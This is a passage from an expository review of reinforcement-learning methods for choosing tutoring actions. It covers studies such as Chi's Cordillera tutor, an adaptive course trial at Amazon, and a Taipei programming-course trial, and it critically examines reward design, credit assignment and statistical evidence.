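*R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for the step itself, and *T* gives the transition probabilities, as before. The discount *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Here it is 0.9.

With one step left there is no future to consider, so the values are 2 for an unfamiliar student and 10 for a familiar one. With two steps left, the two actions are worth the following for an unfamiliar student:

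$$\text{tell: } 0 + 0.9\,(0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 2) = 6.12$$

$$\text{elicit: } 2 + 0.9\,(0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 2) = 4.52$$

Telling now has the higher value, and the unfamiliar student's value rises from 2 to 6.12. The familiar student's value becomes 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. This recalculation is called a Bellman update, after Richard Bellman, and the next update starts from 6.12 and 19. Value iteration repeats the update until the values stop changing. In this example they settle at 84.4 and 100, the values for a session that never ends. Telling an unfamiliar student still has a higher value than eliciting, at 84.4 compared with 79.3.

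### Cordillera and its random sessions

Real tutors don't come with such a table, so researchers estimate one from logged sessions and then solve it for the best policy, a method they call policy induction. Chi's doctoral dissertation, *Do Micro-Level Tutorial Decisions Matter* (University of Pittsburgh, 2009), applied it to Cordillera, a tutor that teaches college students about work and energy through typed dialogue.

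The dissertation's main question was whether small teaching decisions affect learning at all. Several earlier studies had suggested that they don't when all students cover the same content. In one set of experiments on cardiovascular physiology, students learned more with a tutor than without one, but they learned as much from a simple program that answered each error with a short text as from a sophisticated dialogue program or an expert human tutor. Chi therefore held the content constant by having every student read the same textbook and solve the same seven problems, with the same steps in the same order.

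Only two kinds of decision varied. At many steps Cordillera either told the student the next piece of the solution or asked the student for it. For example, it could state that the definition of kinetic energy applies to a moving rock, or ask which principle applies. After some steps it also chose whether to go into the reason for the answer. When a student correctly answered that a rock's kinetic energy doesn't reveal the direction of its motion, the tutor could move on or go into the reason, which is that kinetic energy depends only on mass and speed. If it went into the reason, it again chose between telling and asking. Because software of the time often misread typed answers, human helpers matched each answer to the closest one on a list, but they had no influence on what the tutor did next.

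In the first study, Cordillera made all these decisions at random. A tutor that follows fixed rules never tries some actions in some situations, so its logs contain no data on their effects. Seventy students without college physics signed up in the autumn of 2007, and 64 finished. They spent 4 to 9 hours with the tutor, which made about 305 decisions per student. Average scores on a 33-question test rose from 48% to 62%, a normalized gain of 0.29, so the tutor seems to have taught a fair amount even with random decisions. The students had read the textbook before the pre-test, so the gain came from the sessions or from seeing the same questions twice.

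### From the logs to a policy

To turn the logs into a Markov decision process, Chi described the student's situation with features that software could compute during a session. The initial list had 18, including the number of tells since the last question, the time since the current principle last came up, the difficulty of the problem and the student's share of correct answers on that principle. Chi split most of them at the median into "high" and "low". But 18 two-valued features give 262,144 possible states, and 64 students had produced only about 19,500 decisions. Chi therefore limited each policy to four features, one from each of four categories, which leaves about 16 states.

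As in the toy case, each transition probability is then estimated as the number of times an action led from one state to another, divided by the number of times the tutor took that action in the first state. Chi induced a separate policy for each principle, assuming that the best way to teach kinetic energy may not be the best way to teach spring energy. This divides the data further. Each student faced about eight tell-or-elicit decisions on the definition of work, for a total of 512 across all students. With 16 states and two actions, that leaves an average of 16 observations for each state-action pair.

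Small counts matter because the solution method ignores how many cases each estimate is based on. An action that led to a certain state in 3 of 10 cases gets an estimated probability of 0.3, the same as one that did so in 300 of 1,000. A toolkit by Joel Tetreault and Diane Litman, which Chi used, addresses this by drawing a thousand alternative sets of probabilities that fit the counts and recalculating the policy's expected reward under each. The spread of the results indicates how reliable the estimate of expected reward is.

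The reward was the student's normalized gain on the test questions about the relevant principle, given only after the last decision. The toolkit solves the model with policy iteration, a close relative of value iteration that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Because every decision before the last earned zero, the first update gives value only to states from which the session can end, and each further update carries that value one decision further back. The data contained thousands of decisions but only 64 final results.

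Some earlier tutors avoided the wait by using a reward that was available sooner. Chi describes a system by Beck and colleagues whose policy minimized time per problem and made students faster. Barnes and Stamper built hints for a logic tutor from a map of the steps earlier students had taken in their proofs, with a reward of 100 for completing the proof, −10 for each wrong state and −1 for each action. Their method could supply a hint more than 80% of the time. Both rewards are much easier to learn from than a test score, but they measure how well the student gets through the current problem rather than how much the student learns.

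### Three rounds of policies

Chi induced the first policies with a coarse reward, which for each principle was +100 for students above the median normalized gain and −100 for those below it. This produced 33 policies, 22 for choosing between telling and eliciting and 11 for choosing between justifying and skipping. Cordillera then used them to teach a new group of students. When a step involved several principles whose policies disagreed, the tutor followed the policy with the highest predicted reward. The new group learned no more than the students taught by random decisions.

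The new tell-or-elicit policies failed even though the model had predicted success. Half of the students had a reward of +100 and half had −100, so random decisions would earn about zero on average, but the policies' predicted reward was positive for all eight main principles, from 4.8 for kinetic energy to 54.2 for work. Chi blamed the method for choosing features. Other methods applied to the same data produced policies with higher predicted rewards for all eight principles, for example 44.3 instead of 9.4 for spring energy. But these predictions came from the same 64 students as the first ones, which had failed, so they are weak evidence that the policies would work. Searching through more sets of features also makes it more likely that one will fit noise in the data.

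For the third study, Chi enlarged the list to 50 features, allowed up to six per policy and tried eleven ways of selecting them. The policies were trained on the random sessions, the second group's sessions and both combined. Chi also changed the reward, training one set of policies, NormGain, to maximize normalized gain and another, InvNormGain, to maximize its inverse, which favoured decisions that contributed little or nothing to learning. New students were randomly assigned to one set or the other.

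| Policies | Learned from | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random decisions | Nothing | None | Scores rose from 48% to 62% |
| First induced set | Random sessions | +100 or −100, split at the median gain | No better than random decisions |
| NormGain | Sessions of both earlier groups | Normalized gain | Learned more than the InvNormGain group |
| InvNormGain | Sessions of both earlier groups | Inverse of normalized gain | Learned less than the NormGain group |

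In the third study, small decisions changed how much students learned even with the content held constant, which answers Chi's question. The study is less conclusive about how good the NormGain policies were, because it compared them with policies designed to teach badly. The evidence that the NormGain policies beat an ordinary tutor is less direct. Chi reports on a project page, *Induction of Adaptive Pedagogical Tutorial Tactics*, that the final group also had significantly higher post-test scores and normalized gains than the two earlier groups. These groups studied at different times and students were not randomly assigned among them, so differences between the recruits could account for some of the gap.

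*When is tutorial dialogue more effective than step-based tutoring?* (Chi, Jordan and VanLehn) compared Cordillera using induced policies with Andes, the physics tutor that marks each step green or red, and found that Cordillera taught significantly better. The two tutors differed in both policy and tutoring style, so either or the combination could explain the result. *An evaluation of pedagogical tutorial tactics for a natural language tutoring system* (2011), the journal article on the three studies, concludes that content and practice help students learn even when the tutor's tactics are poor, and that students learn more when the tactics are good.

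Later work in Chi's group distinguished decisions about how to handle a whole problem from decisions about whether to tell or elicit a single step. A method that treats them alike has to handle both in one long sequence of decisions. *Improving Student Learning Through Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Induced Pedagogical Policies* (Zhou, 2020) reports that a policy that distinguished these levels was significantly more effective than both a random baseline and a policy from a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action with a neural network.

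### Scheduling a short course

Chi's policies stayed fixed while each group of students used them. Bassen, Balaji and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, instead let the algorithm learn while people were taking the course. The course taught elementary linear algebra to Amazon employees and took at most about 90 minutes. It had twelve activities of around five minutes each: a video, a written description, a worked example and a practice question for each of three skills. After a six-question pre-test, the algorithm repeatedly chose either an activity that the learner hadn't done or the post-test, which ended the course. Its inputs were the learner's pre-test answers, the activities completed and the score on each, but not the order of the activities, because including the order made the algorithm learn too slowly.

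The reward combined improvement on the test with a charge for the learner's time. The algorithm received 1 point for each activity it assigned. When it finally assigned the post-test, it received another point plus the improvement on each question, minus 1.2 for every activity. Adding these up over a course with *H* activities gives

$$\text{total} = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{6} \max(0,\ \text{post}_i - \text{pre}_i) - 0.2\,H.$$

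One more correct answer therefore offsets the penalty for five activities, or about 25 minutes. The algorithm receives 3.2 points when a learner improves on three questions after four activities, and 2.6 when a learner improves on four questions after all twelve. It should therefore choose the shorter course, even though the learner gains less from it. Atkinson's fourth ingredient, the scale for costs and payoffs, requires a designer to make this trade-off. Bassen and colleagues tried many penalties on simulated students and chose 0.2 per activity because it shortened the course considerably without reducing test improvement under most conditions.

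The algorithm receives 1 point immediately after each activity, and these points are subtracted at the end, so they don't change the total. In simulation, this timing made the algorithm try longer courses first, which keeps the earliest learners from being sent to the test with almost no teaching.

The formula also ignores any question that a learner got right before the course and wrong after it. Bassen and colleagues found that this made the algorithm learn faster and more steadily, since many such cases are lucky guesses on the pre-test or slips on the post-test. But someone who learns nothing and has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on each test will, on average, go from wrong to right on a quarter of the questions, which adds 1.5 points over six questions. The formula doesn't subtract the equally common changes from right to wrong, so it also can't detect when an activity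 confuses people about something they already knew.

The algorithm was proximal policy optimization, which uses two neural networks. One gives the probability of assigning each possible next activity, and the other predicts future reward. When a learner's result is better than predicted, the algorithm makes the choices that led to it more likely, but limits how much each update can change the probabilities. Bassen and colleagues chose this algorithm because in simulation it improved within hundreds of decisions, while Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action in each state, needed tens of thousands.

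### The trial at Amazon

The researchers compared the algorithm with a fixed course, in which everyone did all twelve activities in an order chosen by an instructional designer, and a self-directed course, in which learners chose activities from a menu. Of the 1,987 people who enrolled, 1,830 were in the algorithm's version, 91 in the fixed course and 66 in the self-directed course.

| The algorithm's learners, compared with | Learning gain | Activities completed | Dropout |
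|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed course | Higher (*p* < 0.05) | Fewer (*p* < 0.01) | No significant difference |
| Self-directed course | No significant difference | Fewer (*p* < 0.01) | Lower (*p* < 0.05) |

The average number of activities fell from about ten for early learners to about four for later ones, while gains and completion rates stayed steady. By the end, the algorithm also took prior knowledge into account. Among the last 200 learners, each extra point on the pre-test was associated with 0.6 fewer activities.

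Learning gains were measured only for people who finished, which weakens the comparison with the self-directed course, where more people dropped out. Bassen and colleagues suggest that less motivated learners may have left that course, raising the average gain of those who stayed. Learners in the fixed course did every activity and still gained less, which is harder to explain. The order of the activities may have mattered, or people may have stopped paying attention during material they already knew.

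The small comparison groups are a further weakness. The plan was to assign 2.5% of participants, about 50 people, to each alternative course. The fixed course had 91, far more than chance would produce, so the groups may have differed in ways that random assignment normally prevents. *Adaptive guidance for online learning environments* (Bassen, 2020), a dissertation covering the same trial, makes the more modest claim that the algorithm reduced the number of activities needed for the same learning gains. The trial supports this claim better, since the drop in activities is large and consistent.

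Learners' reactions were consistent with the penalty for time. Overall, 62% said the number of activities was just right, 24% said there were too few and 16% said there were too many, though only 7% of the final 200 learners said there were too many. Some thought the course was too short, and one asked whether there were "only two short videos". For a later version, Bassen and colleagues suggest removing the time penalty, because unnecessary activities might lower test scores enough for the algorithm to avoid them anyway. They also suggest letting the algorithm assign the same activity more than once, with a cap on the total number, and adding a penalty for losing a learner.

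### A guide in a mathematics story

*Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023) used a penalty of that kind. The software teaches children in grades 3 to 5 about volume through a story about whether a boat can carry a box of chocolates. The child measures the box, works out how many chocolates fit inside and calculates their weight. A monster character that the child has chosen replies to chat messages in one of four ways: a direct hint, a prompt that points towards the idea, general encouragement or a smiley face. Reinforcement learning chose the type of reply, using the child's grade, pre-test score, mathematics anxiety, progress through the task, failed attempts and three scores computed from the child's last message.

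The reward for each child was

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} \max(0,\ \text{post}_i - \text{pre}_i) - 0.013\,n_{\text{hints}} + 0.1\,n_{\text{helpful}} - 8\,q,$$

where *q* is 1 if the child quit early and 0 otherwise, and *n*<sub>helpful</sub> counts how often the child marked a reply as helpful. Quitting cost as much as the whole eight-question test could earn. The charge for hints was tiny, since it took 77 hints to cancel one correct answer. The helpful clicks brought a rating back into the reward, and ten of them were worth as much as learning to answer another question.

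In the first study, 269 children used the story with the guide and 70 used a control version with the same mathematics tasks but no story, guide or hints. The algorithm, again proximal policy optimization, updated its policy 28 times as children finished, but the policy had not settled by the end. Ruan and colleagues think that recruiting from new sources during the study changed the mix of children, and that each update used data from too few children to average out their differences. A good policy could look bad if many children in a batch had scored near the top of the pre-test, because those children had almost no room to improve.

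The researchers then used the logs to train a fixed policy for a second study. They compared two methods. One trained a network to imitate the probabilities that the changing policy had assigned during the first study. The other used importance sampling, which reweights the logged sessions, to look for a policy with a higher estimated reward. Imitation did better in most of their tests on held-out data, so the second study used what was, in effect, an average of the first study's policies. Its 35 children came from a broader range of places and from lower-income areas than those in the first study.

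| | Study 1, control | Study 1, guide | Study 2, control | Study 2, guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children analysed | 68 | 258 | 18 | 17 |
| Pre-test (out of 8) | 5.46 | 4.87 | 4.06 | 3.41 |
| Post-test (out of 8) | 5.89 | 5.72 | 3.83 | 4.12 |
| Average gain | 0.44 | 0.84 | −0.22 | 0.70 |

The gain was larger with the guide in both studies, but neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.2 and 0.28), and neither was the difference in normalized gain. Results were more encouraging for children who began with 0 to 2 points. With the guide they gained an average of 2.02 points in the first study and 2.29 in the second, while children who began higher did about as well in both versions. The difference between low scorers with and without the guide in the second study had *p* = 0.013, but this comparison involved only seven children with the guide and five without, and the difference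 was not significant after correcting for testing several groups.

Reinforcement learning may have had little to do with these gains. The control version lacked the story, the guide and any hints, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing replies well helped more than simply having replies. Ruan and colleagues point to an earlier study in which a story with ordinary hints brought no benefit, which suggests that the story alone wasn't responsible. A guide that chose its replies at random would have been a closer comparison.

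In the first study, children with the guide also spent about 39 minutes on the task, compared with 10 minutes in the control group. Ruan and colleagues think the extra time is unlikely to explain the gains, because it was similar for low, middle and high scorers while only the low scorers benefited. But an extra half hour on a volume problem could easily help a child who can't yet solve it without changing the score of a child who already can.

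An analysis of the fixed policy's choices found that only pre-test score and mathematics anxiety had much influence. Children with higher pre-test scores were more likely to get direct hints, and anxious children with low scores were more likely to get prompts. Ruan and colleagues suggest this is because struggling children need practice at working things out, while the others don't. But the policy is an average over an unfinished learning process, so the pattern may partly reflect noise.

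### Why low scorers seem to gain most

Other studies have reported a similar pattern. Ruan and colleagues cite work in which personalized software did about as well as the alternative on average but gave the most help to students who started with low scores or worked slowly. A plausible reason is that strong students can fill the gaps in a poor explanation and learn from almost any reasonable teaching, so the tutor's choices matter more for weaker students.

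The reward can also steer the algorithm towards low scorers. A child who gets all eight pre-test questions right can't add to the test part of the reward, whatever the guide says, while a child who gets only one right can add up to seven points. An algorithm that learns from differences in reward will therefore learn mostly what works for children who started low, even if nobody decided to give them priority.

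The same limit on scores can create the pattern even when the teaching helps everyone equally. For example, a tutor might teach every child enough to answer two more questions on an eight-question test, while the control group learns nothing.

| Pre-test | Post-test | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 1.00 |

The tutor helped the weaker child twice as much as the stronger one by raw gain, but it helped the stronger child more than three times as much by normalized gain. In the first volume study, the test was easy for many of the children. Among those who completed a later engagement survey, 57% of the control group had scored 6 or more on the pre-test, compared with 43% of those with the guide. The test's maximum score therefore limited the control group's average more.

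Chance also inflates the low scorers' gains, because the lowest group includes children who were unlucky on the pre-test. If scores on two versions of the test have a correlation of 0.7 and the average is 4.9, a child who scored 1 would on average score about 2.2 on the second test without learning anything. That rise of about 1.2 points would be more than half of the low scorers' gain with the guide. Low scorers in the control group should improve in the same way, so the fair measure is the difference between the two groups. In the first study that difference was not significant, and the control group had only 14 low scorers.

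Testing several groups of students also makes a false positive more likely. Ruan and colleagues made six comparisons, one for each of three pre-test groups in two studies. If the guide had no effect on anyone, the chance that at least one comparison reached *p* < 0.05 would still be about 26%. The simplest correction multiplies each *p*-value by the number of comparisons, which turns 0.013 into 0.078. Sample size is also a problem. If half the students are low scorers, estimating how the effect differs between the halves takes about four times as many students as estimating the overall effect with the same precision, so a trial too small to detect an average benefit can rarely show which students benefited.

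Even if the tutor does help some children more than others, they may not need different teaching. As with the CK-12 hints, the same replies could suit all the children and help the weakest most. To find out whether the volume tutor's personalization matters, researchers would have to compare the tutor with a guide that ignores the pre-test and anxiety scores, and use a test hard enough that the strongest children can still improve.

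## Learning from a test score that arrives late

The Cordillera tutor made about 305 decisions for each student but received only one number as its reward, the student's normalized gain. A high gain could have come from a question in the first hour, an explanation in the fifth, or the student's own talent for physics, and there was no way to tell which from the number alone. Working out how much each action contributed to a later result is called the credit assignment problem. Because students take the post-test after the teaching is over, their score is always a delayed reward, meaning one that comes only after a series of actions. An immediate reward follows a single action straight away.

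### One score for many decisions

Reinforcement learning has two standard ways of spreading a final score over the decisions before it. Monte Carlo methods credit every decision with the whole score. This is right on average but noisy, because the score also reflects the student's ability and all the other decisions. Temporal-difference methods adjust the estimated value of each state towards that of the next state. This removes some of the noise, but the early estimates are wrong, and the score's influence moves back only one decision at a time. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) point out that delayed rewards make both the noise and the errors worse.

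A small example shows how slowly a final score affects the values of earlier decisions. Suppose a tutor makes 19 decisions, every student ends with a reward of 1, and each update moves a decision's value a tenth of the way towards the value of the next decision, or towards the reward for the last one. The value of the last decision is halfway to 1 after seven students. The value of the first decision reaches that point after nearly 190 students, even though the example has no noise. An algorithm can shorten the wait by replaying stored sessions many times, but this doesn't add any new scores.

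Real scores are noisy, and averaging out the noise takes many students. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

students in each group. For a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, which would be a respectable result for a change in teaching policy, *n* is about 700. A pre-test lowers the number by accounting for some of the differences between students. If pre-test and post-test scores have a correlation of 0.7, about 355 students per group are enough. The study of the volume tutor analysed 326 children in total in its larger experiment, and Bassen and colleagues had 91 and 66 learners in their comparison courses.

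These numbers apply to the policy as a whole. If the advantage of 0.15 standard deviations came in equal parts from 19 decisions, each decision would be worth about 0.008 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small would take about 250,000 students for each option, because the required number of students grows with the inverse square of the effect. An algorithm doesn't need to detect every effect to choose well on average, and a few decisions may matter much more than the rest. Still, a policy trained on a few hundred final scores can easily fit noise.

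### Rewards during the session

One remedy is to reward something that happens sooner, and time is the easiest thing to measure at every step. *Exploring Induced Pedagogical Strategies Through a Markov Decision Process Framework*, by Shen, Mostafavi and colleagues, lists ten earlier applications of reinforcement learning, most of them in teaching. Eight used immediate rewards, and four of those aimed to save time. One of the four was RLATES, a system by Iglesias and colleagues that guides students through a course on database design. Its students spent significantly less time than students who used a version without reinforcement learning, but did no better on the exam. Saving time without reducing learning is worthwhile, but a reward for speed doesn't steer an algorithm toward the actions that teach more.

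Researchers at North Carolina State University tried immediate rewards that were closer to learning, using Deep Thought, a tutor that teaches undergraduates to write logic proofs by applying one rule at a time. Before each problem, the tutor's policy determines whether the student solves it or reads a worked example, an expert solution shown step by step. In *Reinforcement Learning: the Sooner the Better, or the Later the Better?*, Shen and Chi (2016) compared policies trained on immediate and delayed rewards. With 106 students, they found no significant overall improvement over a policy that chose at random. When they divided the students into fast and slow groups, the choice of policy mattered more for the slow ones.

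Shen and colleagues extended this work to four classroom experiments and reported in 2018 that immediate rewards led to more effective policies than delayed ones, as measured by students' scores on an in-class exam. This result, like their other main results, applies only to what they call the responsive group, the students whose learning depends strongly on the policy. The other students learn about equally well under any of the policies.

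This restriction changes the claim considerably, because a group defined by its sensitivity to the policy will, by definition, have different results under different policies. The comparison is informative only if researchers identify the group using something measured before the policy acts, such as speed on the opening problems. Even then, they can choose from many possible splits and may report the one that happened to work. Shen and colleagues partly address this problem by finding the same kind of interaction in several experiments.

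The average benefit is also smaller when only some students respond to the choice of policy. If a policy raises the scores of half the class by 0.3 standard deviations and does nothing for the rest, the class gains 0.15 on average, and detecting that would take the 700 students per group calculated above. An experiment that divides 106 students between two policies has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least 0.54 standard deviations. Among half of those students, it must be at least 0.77, so effects that reach significance in groups this small tend to be overestimates. But if the finding holds, the other students do equally well under any policy, and a school can give everyone the policy that suits the responsive group.

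An immediate reward can also lead the system to give the wrong hints, because a hint that improves a student's performance on the current problem may reduce what the student learns overall.

### Inferring immediate rewards from the final score

Researchers can try to divide the final score among the decisions that led to it instead of inventing an immediate reward. Sanz Ausin, Azizsoltani and colleagues (2019) did this for Deep Thought in *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pedagogical Policy Induction*. They assumed that each decision has an unseen reward and that a student's unseen rewards, with later ones discounted, add up to the final reward, apart from some noise. They also assumed that similar situations have similar rewards. This makes the problem solvable, because one student's result then helps estimate the rewards of decisions the tutor made for other students.

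For example, suppose a student's final reward is 9 after the tutor made decisions A and B. Assume that each decision's unseen reward is equally likely to be above or below zero, that these rewards all vary equally, and that there is no noise. The best estimate is then 4.5 for each decision. If a second student receives decisions A and C and ends with a reward of 3, the best estimates become 4 for A, 5 for B and −1 for C. These add up to 9 for the first student and 3 for the second, and B gets more credit than A because the student who received it did better. If the tutor always combined A with B, data from more students could not separate their effects, so the method depends on logs in which the tutor varied its decisions.

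The general version uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes how strongly any two unknown quantities are likely to resemble each other. If **r** is the list of unseen rewards, **R** is the list of observed final rewards and *D* is a table that records which decisions belong to which student, the estimate is

$$E[\mathbf{r} \mid \mathbf{R}] = \mu + C D^{T} \left( D C D^{T} + \sigma^2 I \right)^{-1} (\mathbf{R} - D\mu).$$

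Here *μ* is the initial guess for the rewards, *C* contains the assumed similarities between decisions, *σ*² is the variance of the noise and *I* is the identity matrix. The last bracket is the difference between the actual final rewards and those that the initial guess predicts. The formula uses each student's difference to correct the guessed rewards for that student's decisions and for similar decisions elsewhere in the logs. The corrections are smaller when the assumed noise is larger.

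The training data came from 786 students over five semesters. Each student had spent about two hours with the tutor, which made about 19 decisions per student. Sanz Ausin and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on 142 features of the student's situation. They trained one policy on the delayed rewards and another on the inferred ones. In separate semesters, they compared each policy with a random choice between worked examples and problems.

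| | Spring 2018 | Fall 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward used in training | Delayed | Inferred |
| Students who finished, random choice | 41 | 43 |
| Students who finished, trained policy | 33 | 41 |
| Overall difference from random choice | Not significant | Not significant |
| Difference between halves of the class | None found | Only the half with the higher pre-test results gained (*p* = 0.024) |

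Neither policy was significantly better than random choice for the class as a whole. The data therefore support a narrower claim than the one in the abstract, which says the best policy "can outperform" random choice, especially for students with high pre-test scores. The study also never compared the two policies directly. One policy had a significant result in one semester and the other a non-significant result in another, but that difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that inferred rewards work better than delayed ones. Random choice was also a fairly strong baseline, as other research suggests that alternating between worked examples and problems is a good way to teach.

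The results also raise doubt about whether a stable group of students responds to teaching policy. In the 2016 experiment with the same tutor, the slow students were the ones sensitive to the policy. In the fall of 2018, the students who gained were at the other end of the class, with the highest pre-test efficiency (score divided by time taken).

Efficiency was also the measure of success. Each of the tutor's six levels ends with a problem that students must solve without help, scored from −100 to 100. Sanz Ausin and colleagues divided this score by the minutes spent on the level, so that a student who learned the same amount in less time would rate higher. But when the score is negative, the slower student rates higher. A student who scores −50 in 10 minutes has an efficiency of −5, while one who takes 25 minutes to reach the same score has −2. The strong students under random choice had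 an average efficiency of −0.7, compared with 2.9 under the trained policy, so negative values did affect the comparison.

InferNet, a later method from the same group, replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network. The network takes the student's situation and the tutor's action and outputs a reward for that decision, *f*(*s*, *a*). The training procedure adds up the outputs over a student's session and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this sum and the actual final reward:

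$$\Big( R - \sum_t f(s_t, a_t) \Big)^2$$

The network can handle much larger logs because its size does not depend on the number of students. In its basic form, the Gaussian process needs a similarity for every pair of decisions, which comes to more than 200 million for 786 students with 19 decisions each.

Both methods start from the same final scores and assume a way to divide each score into smaller rewards. This can help a tutoring system learn from the scores faster and with less noise, but it adds no information about what students learned, and there is still only one result for each of the 786 students. The advantage over a reward based on time or the next answer is that the inferred rewards add up to approximately the outcome the designers wanted.

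### When a proxy can replace the test

A tutor can also optimize a proxy, a quick measurement that stands in for the later test. A proxy can be useful even if it isn't itself a form of learning. For example, time spent practicing would be a useful proxy if more of it always led to predictably higher exam scores.

Economists face the same problem when they want to know a programme's effects years before the final results arrive. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, in *The Surrogate Index* (2019), combine several short-term outcomes into a prediction of the long-term one and set out the conditions under which this gives the right answer. In terms of a tutor, they are the following:

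- The assignment of students to policies is random, or as good as random given what is known about the students beforehand.
- The proxy captures the whole effect of the policy. Once one knows a student's background and proxy measurements, knowing which policy the student had doesn't improve the prediction of the exam score.
- The relation between the proxy and the exam is the same in the new experiment as in the older data from which the researchers estimated it.

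In teaching, the condition most likely to fail is that the proxy captures the policy's whole effect on the exam. Suppose that in past data, students with 10 points more on practice accuracy scored 5 points more on the exam, mainly because able students do well on both. A new hint policy then raises practice accuracy by 10 points by making each exercise easier, without teaching anything that transfers. The predicted exam gain is 5 points, but the actual gain is zero. A student who reaches 80% with the new hints would have reached 70% without them, and will score on the exam like other 70% students. Expected exam scores therefore differ between policies even for students with the same practice accuracy. The proxy would instead underestimate the gain if the policy taught a useful general method that slowed students down during practice.

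Practice accuracy in this example could correlate almost perfectly with exam scores and still fail the condition. To check the condition, researchers need at least one randomized trial that measures both the proxy and the exam, and the result applies only to the policies in that trial. An algorithm that tries many policies and keeps the ones with the highest proxy scores is especially likely to find one for which the proxy no longer predicts exam scores. The proxy also has to predict the right test, since a score on the day of the lesson may be a poor measure of what students remember a month later.

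### The Taipei trial

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, reports a trial of a policy that optimizes a proxy, with an unassisted exam for students at the end. In 2025, students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python programming course. They all watched the same lectures and used the same chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and was instructed not to give away answers. The researchers randomly assigned half the students to a fixed sequence of practice problems, from easy to hard within each of the ten modules. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem. Homework usually required 15 problems per module, and everyone had to do at least two at each of the three higher levels (medium, hard and very hard).

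The algorithm never received the exam score. Its reward for each problem depended on how closely the difficulty matched a target for the student's estimated skill. The target came from teaching experience and data from a small pilot study, and followed the zone of proximal development, the idea that also inspired ZPDES. A problem at the target level earned 1 point, and the reward dropped by 0.25 for each level away from the target.

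The model behind the target describes how the effort needed to solve a problem falls with practice. Chung and colleagues measure effort in serious attempts, and the share of the initial excess effort that remains after a series of problems simplifies to

$$g = e^{-\tau \sum_i (1.2 + a_i)},$$

where *τ* is the student's learning speed and *aᵢ* is the difficulty of problem *i*, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard. The target is an easy problem while *g* is above 0.6, a medium one down to 0.4, a hard one down to 0.2 and a very hard one below that. A student with *τ* = 0.3 should get two easy problems, one medium and one hard, and then very hard ones from the fifth problem onwards. A student with *τ* = 0.1 should get five easy, two medium and two hard problems first. The ideal sequence depends only on learning speed, so personalization here amounts mostly to estimating one number per student and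 module.

Because the test score arrives late, the algorithm estimates learning from the student's work. Correctness carries little information in this course because students resubmit code until it works. The researchers had a language model count the serious attempts, leaving out resubmissions that changed only typos or formatting. This count explained 14% of the variation in learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw count. The algorithm keeps learner profiles from earlier students and gives more weight to those that fit the new student's attempts. If a fast profile predicts 3 attempts on average and a slow one predicts 6, and the student needs 2, the probability of the fast profile rises from 50% to 83%.

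A second model supplies the starting estimate for each module. It predicts whether a student will be a fast or slow learner based on the difficulty of the problems in earlier modules, the time taken, serious attempts and a language model's rating of the student's chats with the tutor. The rating was high for students who asked for explanations and low for those who asked for answers. Adding signals from the language model raised the chance that the second model ranks a random fast learner above a random slow one from 64% to 72%.

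This design removes most of the credit assignment problem, because the reward for each problem comes immediately. In simulations, a version that considered only the next problem earned an average reward of 0.931, against 0.942 for the full algorithm, which looked ten problems ahead. It is also fairly easy to get a high reward without personalization. When Chung and colleagues trained a neural network on this reward in simulation, the network learned to assign the hardest problem every time, and they had to add a penalty for hard early problems. Under the formula above, a student with *τ* = 0.3 given only very hard problems would yield an average reward of 0.93 over 15 problems. The model assumes that harder problems always teach more, so starting with problems that are too hard lowers the reward only a little.

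Students took the two-hour exam in person, on paper and without digital devices, and outside graders marked it. Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those with personalized sequences scored 0.156 standard deviations higher (*p* = 0.031), or 0.150 after adjusting for background, school and year. Their average score was about 35.5 out of 100, compared with about 31.8 for the other students.

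| Sample | Students | Difference in standard deviations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 770 | 0.156 | 0.072 |
| Main analysis, adjusted | 716 | 0.150 | 0.067 |
| Including final-year students | 924 | 0.116 | 0.063 |
| Including final-year students, adjusted | 839 | 0.114 | 0.058 |

The results are not significant at the 5% level when final-year students are included. These 154 students took a shortened course, and because of technical delays the algorithm ran for only about half of it. This is a good reason to expect a smaller effect, but the researchers had not planned to exclude these students when they preregistered the trial. With around 385 students in each group, the trial had about a 60% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15, even after the adjustments. When trials of this size produce a significant result, the estimated effect tends to be larger than the true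 one.

In this trial, a policy that optimized difficulty matching raised scores on an independent exam, which is much better evidence for a proxy than a correlation would be. Chung and colleagues didn't report whether students whose problems matched the target more closely also did better on the exam, so it is unclear how much the matching itself contributed. The students with personalized sequences solved about as many problems as the others but spent longer on each one. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, they practised for about an hour per module, roughly twice as long as the comparison group.

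Chung and colleagues attribute nearly the whole gain to this extra time. After adjusting for total time on the platform, they estimate the policy's remaining effect at −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.11. This is what one would expect if time met the condition that a proxy captures the whole effect. However, the interval is wide, and motivated students may both practise longer and score higher for other reasons. The researchers estimate that a correlation of about 0.3 between such hidden influences on time and on scores would be enough to eliminate the estimated effect through time. Time would also be a risky reward, since an algorithm can raise it by assigning tedious problems as well as engaging ones.

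Students in the personalized group also received harder problems on average, so difficulty rather than personalization may explain the gain. Chung and colleagues reject this explanation because difficulty had no significant effect on scores in the pilot, where the software set it at random. But that analysis covered only 28 students, and its estimate was a gain of 0.42 standard deviations for each extra level of difficulty, with a standard error of 0.36, so it could not rule out a large effect. A comparison group with a fixed but harder sequence of problems would test the explanation directly.

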